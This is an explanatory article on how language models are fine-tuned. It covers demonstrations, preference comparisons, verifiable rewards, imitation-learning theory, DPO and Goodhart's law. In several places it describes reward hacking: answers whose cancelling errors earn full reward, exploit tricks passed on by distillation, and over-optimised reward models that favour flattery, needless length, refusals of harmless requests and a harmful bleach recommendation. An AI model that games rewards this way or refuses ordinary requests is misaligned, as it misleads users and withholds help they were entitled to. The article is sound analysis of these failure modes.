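# Imitation, preference comparison and verifiable rewards as training signals for language models

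## Three training signals and the human work each needs

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain the network to continue passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. They then fine-tune it, a phase also called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Unlike pretraining, which needs only text, fine-tuning needs a signal of what a good answer is. Three kinds are widely used: answers for the model to copy, human choices between two answers, and rewards from a program that checks the answer. They differ in how much human work they take and in how they go wrong.

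### What fine-tuning changes

Models handle text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model generates after it is the response. To generate a response, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more, and he describes the resulting model as glorified autocomplete. Researchers call a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned a base model.

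Lambert gives the example of the unfinished prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, which is plausible text but a poor answer. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, the numerical weights that determine the probabilities, whereas prompting does not. Türkoğlu (2026) reports in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, and 71.2% when the prompt also contained sample questions with answers. That gain lasts only while the samples are in the prompt.

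Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of a model's responses, so researchers borrow a term from reinforcement learning and call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 20 out of 100 tries, and the fine-tuned model solves it in 90. Both could generate the right solution, but fine-tuning made it the usual outcome. Whether fine-tuning can also bring out solutions the base model would practically never generate is a harder question, and the answer may depend on the training signal.

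Fine-tuning used little computation at first. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the imitation stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Developers have since used a much larger share of their computation for fine-tuning.

### One word problem, three signals

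Take a problem from a school worksheet. A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many remain?

For a demonstration, a person writes the solution: 14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 95 = 73, so 73 rolls remain. Developers gather many prompts with such solutions and adjust the model so that each token of the written solution becomes more probable after the tokens before it. This is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. Developers don't have to define a good solution, because the examples show one. But each example needs an author who can solve the problem and explain it well. And since the model trains on the author's text, it gets no information about the mistakes in its own text.

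For a preference comparison, the model generates two responses, say one that ends at 73 and one that ends at 83, and a person picks the better one. Nobody has to write a solution any more. Lambert gives the example of poetry, where most people can judge which of two poems is better but very few can write a masterpiece. People can also judge which response is more helpful, though nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness. Developers then train a separate reward model on the choices, and it can score any number of new responses without a person. Someone still has to read both responses in each comparison carefully and know enough to catch the subtraction error, and the recorded choice doesn't include the reason for it.

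With a verifiable reward, the person supplies only the number 73. A program, the checker (called a "verifier" in the literature), extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 73. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on post-training, describes the usual setup for mathematics. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, a simple text search finds it, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, the checker runs unit tests. Lambert's example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers; the tests call it with 0, 1 and 10 and compare the outputs with the known values.

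Developers can use one answer key to check as many attempts as they generate. Lambert notes that training with verifiable rewards can go through the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while imitation goes through its examples once or twice. People still have to find problems whose answers a program can match, make sure the key is right, and write the checker. They can't do that for a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no single correct answer. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a sound solution. A response that computes 14 × 12 = 158 and then 158 − 95 = 73 earns the full reward because its two errors cancel.

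Automated checkers save labour but cover fewer tasks. People can write demonstrations for nearly any task and compare responses on any task they can judge. A checker works only on tasks whose outcome a program can test, which I expect excludes most of what people use chatbots for.

### Reward, KL divergence and Goodhart's law

Reward models and checkers both produce a number, the reward, that represents how good a response is. Reinforcement learning uses the reward for trial and error. The model generates several responses to the baker problem, the reward model or checker scores each one, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Because the training text comes from the model itself, if none of the sampled responses arrives at 73, every reward is 0 and there is no higher-scoring response to make more probable.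 *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" for this reason. This is also why developers usually begin with demonstrations.

When the reward comes from a reward model, developers normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. To estimate it, they sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The KL divergence is 0 if nothing has changed and about 2.3 if every response the trained policy gives has become ten times as probable. The common term "KL distance" is loose, since swapping the two models changes the value.

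The reason for the penalty is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A reward model only approximates what human judges like. Its scores are fairly reliable for responses similar to those people compared and much less reliable for others. Continued training toward higher scores favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert lists needless length, flattery and refusals of harmless requests as familiar results. He considers models robust to this problem in mathematics and code, where the checker returns a definite verdict. The two cancelling slips give some reason for doubt, because a matching final number is also a measure that training targets.

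### From the recipe of 2022 to the recipes of 2026

According to Lambert, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons in 2017 to train programs on Atari games, and Ziegler and colleagues first applied the method to language models in 2019. In March 2022, InstructGPT combined it with imitation in a three-step recipe that stayed standard for some years. Türkoğlu reports that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

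*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) covers what followed, up to June 2026. The table's earlier rows come from that survey, and its last three come from the developers' own reports. Direct preference optimisation, which appears twice, trains the model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

| Date | Model | Stages, in order |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Imitation; reward model from human comparisons; reinforcement learning against it |
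| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Imitation; repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds, each with a reward model that selects samples, imitation of those samples, and direct preference optimisation |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Imitation; direct preference optimisation; verifiable rewards |
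| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation; reinforcement learning on reasoning; imitation of selected samples; final reinforcement learning |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Six specialists by reinforcement learning; imitation of their output; one mixed reinforcement learning run |
| January 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Imitation; about six specialists; distillation into one model |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists; distillation into one model |
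| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Imitation; verifiable rewards; two rounds of specialists and distillation |
| July 2026 | Solar Open 2 | Imitation; verifiable rewards; twelve specialists; distillation into one model |
| October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super (NVIDIA) | Imitation; verifiable rewards; specialists; distillation into one model |
| October 2026 | Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | Imitation; distillation; reinforcement learning on reward models, checkers and human feedback |

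Researchers had been rewarding models for correct answers in smaller experiments since 2022 when OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to deploy this kind of training successfully. In November 2024 the Tülu 3 team, which included Lambert, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the main stage of training and used imitation to prepare for it and refine the results.

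A companion model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is the best argument that checkers could replace demonstrations. DeepSeek trained it from the base model without imitation, using rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. Türkoğlu reports that its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run, and trained R1 by imitation twice.

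Preference comparison also remains in use, though in altered form. Reasoning models still use a great deal of training on human feedback, according to Lambert. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using a language model to grade responses for qualities such as helpfulness and safety against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek similarly dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The model itself judged responses against rubrics, and DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations. *What Broke & Why* observes that people who work on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning entirely. However, they start from an "instruct" model, one already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the earlier signals are partly in its weights from the start.

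### Specialists, and the return of imitation

The recipes of 2026 train several copies of a model separately, each by reinforcement learning on one kind of task, and then merge them. Developers adopted this approach because a single run on all the tasks had stopped working well. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a see-saw in which improving one skill worsens another. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that as the number of task types grows, each contributes only a few samples to any one update. Lambert and Timbers also mention that separate teams can train separate specialist models at the same time.

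Adding up the specialists' weight changes loses ability. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that when the mathematics and coding updates of a 7-billion-parameter model were summed, the result did worse on the 2025 AIME than the mathematics specialist alone. The usual method is instead distillation, in which a student model learns to copy the output or the probabilities of teacher models. In the version that spread in 2026, the student generates its own response to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of task computes the probability of each token. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the student and the specialist, which takes the place that the starting model had before. Suppose the student has written "14 × 12 = 1". The mathematics specialist puts nearly all its probability on 6 as the next digit, and training moves the student's probabilities that way.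 The student gets this kind of signal at every token, whereas a checker returns one number at the end of the whole response.

This is imitation again, with a model as the author. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) likens the procedure to interactive imitation learning, in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Ordinary demonstrations can't provide these corrections because they show only the path the author took. Models now produce much of the ordinary demonstration data too. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's imitation stage, NVIDIA drew 3.7 million mathematics samples from two DeepSeek models. For chat, it sampled several responses from another developer's model and used a reward model to choose among them.

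Merging has spread since the summer but is not universal. *Motif 3* (August 2026) describes six specialists. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports the full sequence for the larger model, while the smaller one stops after imitation and verifiable rewards. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the scheme to a medical model, with one specialist per task category and a reward suited to each. Other developers order the stages differently. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation in the middle and ends with reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) trains a very small model, starting with distillation and continuing with preference pairs, imitation and reinforcement learning. Earlier in the year, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 did not use this kind of merging either, though the last two used other forms of distillation between stages.

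*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that merging specialist teachers into one student keeps the peak performance of the strongest teacher in all domains, but its results fall a little short of that. The merged model matched or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, mostly by less than a point. On BrowseComp, a test of web search, it scored 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7, and in creative writing the score fell from 90.1 before the merger to 86.2 after. The choice of teacher also matters. When the researchers in *MOPD* (2026) replaced a mathematics specialist trained from the student's own base model with a stronger model of different origin, training became unstable, and one variant collapsed around step 18.

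Some developers switch the checkers off during the merger, as in *Motif 3* and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. The latter argues that this leaves no opportunity for reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way that misses the purpose of the task. It also argues that the specialists' rewards are already implicit in their probabilities. If so, any trick a specialist learned for exploiting its checker is implicit there too, and the student will copy it along with the skill. The report also acknowledges that a reward term might have helped the student surpass its teachers. The developers gave up that possibility because they wanted only to match twelve models that were already strong.

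## What imitation can reach in theory

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained only to copy does no better than those it copies. It follows from the training objective only under certain conditions, which developers can often change. Many people believe it about human demonstrations, and Solar Open 2's developers accepted that a student model that only copies its teachers might not surpass them.

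### Training toward the demonstrators' distribution

A demonstration is a prompt x and a response of H tokens, a₁ to a_H. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible over all the demonstrations:

Σ over demonstrations, Σ over tokens h = 1 … H, of log π(aₕ | x, a₁ … aₕ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, and each term is the log of the probability it gives to the token the author wrote, given everything before that token. Token probabilities multiply, so the inner sum is the log-probability of the whole response. Maximising the full sum is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the distribution that makes the observed data most probable (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*). Practitioners usually minimise the negative average of this sum, which they call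 the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose 100 people solve the baker problem, whose answer is 73. Seventy write 73 and thirty write 83. If the model assigns probability q to 73 and 1 − q to 83, the average log-probability of their answers is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. A model that answers 73 nine times out of ten gets −0.76, because it leaves only 10% for an answer that 30 people wrote. Training on these demonstrations would therefore lower that model's accuracy on this problem from 90% to 70%.

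For any set of responses, the cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the demonstrators' responses, which measures how varied they are, plus the KL divergence between the demonstrators' distribution and the model's. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, mistakes included. This KL divergence is an average over what the demonstrators wrote, whereas the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is an average over what the policy generates. A demonstrated mistake therefore adds a lot to the loss if the model gives it a probability near zero.

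Real training sets are finite, so the match is approximate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that if training on n demonstrations chooses among |Π| candidate policies, and one of them matches the demonstrators exactly, then with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between copy and demonstrators is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is 0 when they are the same. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" is an arbitrary policy, so the guarantee doesn't require good demonstrators.

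### The ceiling, and a vote that gets past it

Rohatgi and colleagues show that if responses are scored between 0 and 1 by any standard, the copy's average score is below the demonstrators' average by at most this Hellinger distance. Applying the same inequality to one minus the score shows that the copy's average can't be more than that distance above theirs either. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the distance is at most 0.061, so if the demonstrators are right 70% of the time, the copy is right between 64% and 76% of the time. With a million demonstrations, the copy's accuracy is within one percentage point of the demonstrators'.

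A close copy, sampled once per prompt, scores about what its demonstrators score on average, and that is the ceiling for single samples. *What Broke & Why* (Verma) claims more broadly that a model imitating a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator, which is wrong when the model is sampled more than once.

A model that perfectly imitates demonstrators who are right 70% of the time on every question can be more accurate than they are if we sample three responses and keep the answer that at least two of them share. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the vote is right at least 78.4% of the time. If the wrong answers never agree with one another, one right answer and two wrong ones make a three-way tie, and breaking such ties at random raises the figure to 84.7%. This improvement requires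 two more responses per question but no further human work.

The gain depends on how errors are distributed across questions. The table uses a strict majority, and all its figures come from the binomial formula.

| How often demonstrators are right | One sample | Vote of 3 | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 78.4% | 95.0% |
| Always on seven questions in ten, never on the other three | 70% | 70% | 70% |
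| 40% on every question, with one wrong answer shared by the rest | 40% | 35.2% | 21.3% |

In the second row, the demonstrators share their errors. For example, a class might have learned to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so every pupil gets 133 for 168 − 95. A model that copies them perfectly also gets 133 every time, so voting changes nothing. In the third row, the most common answer is wrong, so voting lowers accuracy. The model draws each sample independently in all three rows, but voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one for that question. You can't tell whether it is from a demonstrator's average accuracy.

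Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it works for arithmetic but not for essays. Where it works, developers can train the model to imitate the winning responses, so that a single sample gets the benefit of the vote.

### One slip in a long response

The discussion so far assumed that the model copies the demonstrators closely, which is harder when responses are long. Suppose the model starts the baker problem with 14 × 12 = 158. If every demonstrator wrote 168 there, no demonstration continues from 158, so none shows a person noticing the mistake and correcting it. The model may subtract 95 and answer 63, or its later steps may become incoherent.

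Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound and that the bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the copy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured along the expert's own path, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over T steps, the copy's total loss is then at most the expert's plus T²ε. One factor of T arises because the first slip can come at any step, and the other because that slip can spoil every step after it. At a rate of one slip in 10,000 steps, the bound allows 1 extra unit of loss over 100 steps and 100 units over 1,000.

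The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a slip persists until a second slip undoes it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if slips did not persist.

If the expert can recover from a slip within a few steps, the copy's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to T, provided the copy has learned to act like the expert in the states it reaches itself. DAgger, an interactive imitation learning algorithm, trains the copy on all the corrections gathered so far. A human expert would have to read the model's failed solutions and supply the correct next step at each point, which is more work than writing one good solution. The specialist models in the 2026 recipes supply these corrections automatically.

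The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, while Foster, Block and Misra asked how low n complete demonstrations would push it. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the copy falls short of the expert by at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the most reward a whole response can earn. The length of the response does not appear in this bound. To prove it, they bound the chance that the copy and the expert differ anywhere in the response. Up to the first difference the two have written the same text, so this chance is the same whichever of them is writing, and the proof doesn't need to analyze how the copy behaves in unfamiliar states. A copy that does differ loses at most R.

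Several conditions hold this result up:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- Training must use the log-probability objective and come close to its optimum.
- The model must use the same weights at every step, as language models do. If each step had its own weights, log |Π| would grow with the length.
- The total reward must have a fixed limit, as when a response earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If every step earns a reward of its own, R grows with the length and so does the shortfall.

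Human demonstrators don't satisfy the assumption that the expert always responds the same way, since two people rarely write the same solution. For experts whose responses vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the shortfall. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If total reward has a fixed limit, the bound still doesn't depend on length. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case again grows with the square of the length.

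Foster and colleagues also tested this in experiments. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the copy and the expert stayed about the same or shrank as they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps. In their one language task, they trained a small transformer to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, then trained a second one on its output. The second fell further behind the first on longer sequences. They attribute this to the expert's growing complexity, and a rough measure of complexity computed from the expert's weights did rise with length, which is consistent with the theorem. But developers who want a model to write longer solutions usually want harder ones too, so the bracket task may better predict what they will see.

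In practice, the condition that probably fails most often is that the model can match the demonstrators exactly. A small student may be unable to represent a large teacher, or a demonstrator may have information the model lacks, as when a worksheet's author used a calculator. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then compound again. In the cases they construct, the best available model is within a Hellinger distance ε of the demonstrators, but training produces one at a distance of about ε√H. For ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, the possible gap grows from one percentage point to 32.

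In theory, a statistical estimator can avoid amplifying errors as the text gets longer, but it requires too much computation to use in practice. Any objective that adds up a loss token by token, as cross-entropy does, can amplify errors in proportion to length. For a simplified class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

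### Predicting text and writing it

So far, the demonstrator has been at least as able as the copy needs to be. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that copying text can take more skill than writing it, so a model trained on human text need not level off at human ability. He was writing about pretraining, where the demonstrations are text from the internet.

Yudkowsky's first example is a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. An author picks 101 and 103, multiplies them and writes 10403, 101, 103. A model that predicts the line from left to right sees 10403 and has to factor it to put a high probability on 101. If it picks a three-digit prime at random, it gives 101 a probability of 1 in 143, a loss of about 5 nats. If it can factor, and the smaller prime always comes first, its loss is close to 0. The objective therefore rewards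 factoring, although the author only had to multiply. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will be able to factor the products of large primes.

Other examples are closer to ordinary text. Predicting the numbers in a paper's results section means anticipating how the experiment turned out. Some passages took hours to write, but the model must predict each word as it comes. Predicting someone's mistake requires knowing which mistake that person will make, and Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

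All of this is consistent with the optimum of the cross-entropy loss. A perfect copy matches the probability of each token given the text so far, and after 10403 the next tokens are nearly certain. The copy's ability can't be inferred from the author's, because the author may have done the work in a different order from the text.

Several people who replied to the post accepted that conclusion but criticized the argument for it. One complained that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about the task they train on. Yudkowsky also wrote that this task is harder than being an actual human, and critics objected that he was comparing a task with a level of ability. Being human is a task too, and cleverer people do better at it. A defender replied that Yudkowsky meant only that the task has room for more than human ability, as chess and computing digits of pi do, and that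 many people get this wrong about text. Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are predictors of their own sense data at the level where models are predictors of tokens.

A more practical objection is that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular network will reach, which depends on the network's design and limits. The objection seems right, and the argument's defenders conceded it. The argument removes one reason to expect a plateau at human level but gives no estimate of how far a real model will get.

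Predicting text also differs from generating it. One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, on how a model trained to predict can generate text like its training data when sampled token by token. The ceiling applies again when a model is used this way. A model that can predict that a pupil will write 133 will also write 133 when it continues that pupil's worksheet, even if it could work out a different answer.

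### Average, best and anyone

"No better than the demonstrators" can therefore mean no better than their average, no better than the best of them, or no better than anyone could demonstrate.

Imitation can most easily beat the average demonstrator, either by voting or by discarding weak demonstrations, though someone or something has to identify the weak ones. Beating the best demonstrator is only a little harder. Suppose Ann is right on 90% of algebra problems and 50% of geometry problems, and Ben is the reverse. Each scores 70% on an even mix, and so does a model that copies both of them on everything. A model trained on Ann's algebra and Ben's geometry scores 90% on each subject. Without sorting the data, a majority vote of three answers scores 78.4% on the same mix, which also beats both Ann and Ben.

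If nobody can solve a problem, neither voting nor selection helps, because there are no right answers to choose. Demonstrations can still go beyond what people can do when someone builds the problem from its answer. For example, someone who multiplies primes together can write a correct demonstration of factoring the product, even if nobody could factor it without knowing the primes. The model might also generalise beyond its examples. The theorems neither guarantee this nor rule it out when the model imitates its examples inexactly. Experiments on weak-to-strong training and on models that outplay their demonstrators test whether models generalise this way.

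On this last limit, Verma claims that imitation can reach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge. He describes a search agent trained on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, found the results thin and searched again. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that more examples wouldn't have helped, since nobody can demonstrate every situation in which a second search is worthwhile. But the guarantee from Foster and colleagues requires only enough demonstrations and a model that can represent the expert's rule for when to stop. The agent may have failed because it had too few examples, or because the experts relied on knowledge missing from the traces, such as which websites to distrust. In the second case, more traces of the same kind wouldn't have supplied that knowledge.

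## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the theory of over-optimisation

A model that copies its demonstrators makes their mistakes as often as they do, whereas comparisons let developers favour the better responses among those a model already gives. However, the model is then trained to increase a score estimated from limited data, and most of the theory concerns what happens where that estimate is wrong.

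### From choices to scores

Developers sample pairs of responses from a model that has already trained on demonstrations. To turn people's choices between them into scores, they assume that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the scores determine how often people choose one response over another:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

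This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, people choose each response half the time. If one response scores 1 point higher, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, they choose it 95% of the time. Conversely, if people choose A over B four times out of five, A's score is higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

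The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For a chosen response a and a rejected response b, training minimises −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to two solutions of the baker problem, one ending at 73 and one at 83, and the person chose 73. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, and training raises the score of the chosen solution and lowers that of the other. Once the chosen solution scores 3 points higher, the loss is about 0.05 and this pair has little further effect.

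The formula puts all the responses to a prompt on one scale. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it predicts that they choose A over C 94% of the time. It can't represent circular preferences, where people usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The score measures what people choose, which may differ from what is good. If most labellers overlook the subtraction slip and like the tidier layout of the response that ends at 83, that response gets the higher score, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce the error.

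### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

The next step adjusts the policy π to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting policy π₀. For each prompt, developers maximise

(average of r over responses sampled from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the penalty weight. This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, write qᵢ for the starting probability of response i, pᵢ for its new probability and rᵢ for its score. The objective is Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Now define a candidate policy p*:

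p*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z = Σ qⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = β log(p*ᵢ/qᵢ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective makes the q's cancel and leaves

β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when p = p*, so p* is the best policy. To get p*, we multiply each starting probability by the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty weight β, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. We call 1/β the optimisation strength. At strength 0 the starting probabilities don't change, and at very high strength nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

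Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model has three possible responses. A vague one has starting probability 0.60 and true value 0. A correct one has probability 0.39 and true value 1. A long, confident one that recommends chlorine bleach, which ruins wool, has probability 0.01 and true value −2. The reward model gives the first two responses their true values but gives the bleach response 3. The table applies the formula to this example.

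| Strength 1/β | Vague | Correct | Bleach | Learned reward | True value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.69 | 1.97 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from the vague response to the correct one. The true value peaks at a strength of about 0.56, and past about 0.96 the model is worse than before training. At strength 2, the formula multiplies the correct response's weight by 7.4 and the bleach response's weight by 403, which makes up for the bleach response's rarity. The learned reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to find the peak.

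The score is wrong because labellers rarely see the bleach response, which appears in only about 2% of the pairs sampled from the starting model. The reward model's score for it therefore depends mostly on other comparisons, in which long, confident answers may well have been the better ones.

### What PPO and DPO do with the formula

With three responses, p* is easy to calculate by hand. For a language model, though, Z is a sum over every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so developers have to reach the optimum indirectly.

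Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have usually chosen for this. Each sampled response earns r − β(log π − log π₀), its score minus a penalty for how much more probable it has become. A second network, the value function, predicts this penalised reward, and the update makes responses that beat the prediction more probable. At the optimum, every response earns the same penalised reward, so none beats the prediction and the policy stops changing. For the table's probabilities at strength β = 1, this reward is log Z ≈ 0.62, which is 1 − log(0.570/0.39) for the correct response, 0 − log(0.322/0.60) for the vague response and 3 − log(0.108/0.01) for the bleach response.

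The "proximal" in PPO refers to a limit on how far each update can move the policy from its own recent version. This limit is separate from the KL penalty, but it also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit KL penalty did, and they didn't know why. In their runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

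PPO is laborious, since developers must train several networks and keep sampling from the policy. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes the solution and runs it backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the logarithmic form above, r = β log(p*/q) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the β log Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

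−log σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

Developers minimise the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss on the recorded pairs much as they would train a reward model, without sampling from the policy during training. The policy defines a reward, β log(π/π₀), and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this form can represent any set of Bradley-Terry scores.

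Take β = 1. If training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the implied reward for a exceeds that for b by log 4, which corresponds to people choosing a 80% of the time. If people do choose a that often, the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel and training leaves the pair unchanged. If every label favours a, no finite ratio minimises the loss. Each labelled pair's gradient is proportional to the probability that the current policy implies for the choice opposite to the label. This weight is one half at the start, when π = π₀, and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. In experiments without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

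*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as a way to avoid the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. DPO does remove that engineering problem, but its optimum is the same p* for the scores implied by its pairs. If the comparisons imply a score of 3 for the bleach response, the table applies unchanged. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO keeps the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference to π₀.

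### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The bleach score was wrong for one particular reason, and scores that are wrong for other reasons lead to different outcomes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, and Gao and colleagues applied these categories to reward models.

In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. If a response's value and the noise in its score are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores x above average has an expected value x times Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(noise)) above average. With equal variances, a response that scores 4 above average is on average 2 better. Expected value still rises whenever the score does, so regressional failure explains why gains are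 smaller than the scores suggest, but it can't explain a decline like the one in the table.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, describes it as the easiest kind to overcome, by using Bayes' rule to discount the measure. Both can be right, because discounting can't recover the information that the noise destroyed, but it can change which response scores highest. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the bleach response's score of 3 has a noise variance of 9 because it rests on hardly any comparisons. Its discounted score is 0.3, well below that of the correct response. To discount scores this way, a developer would need to know how noisy each one is, but ordinary reward models output only a single number.

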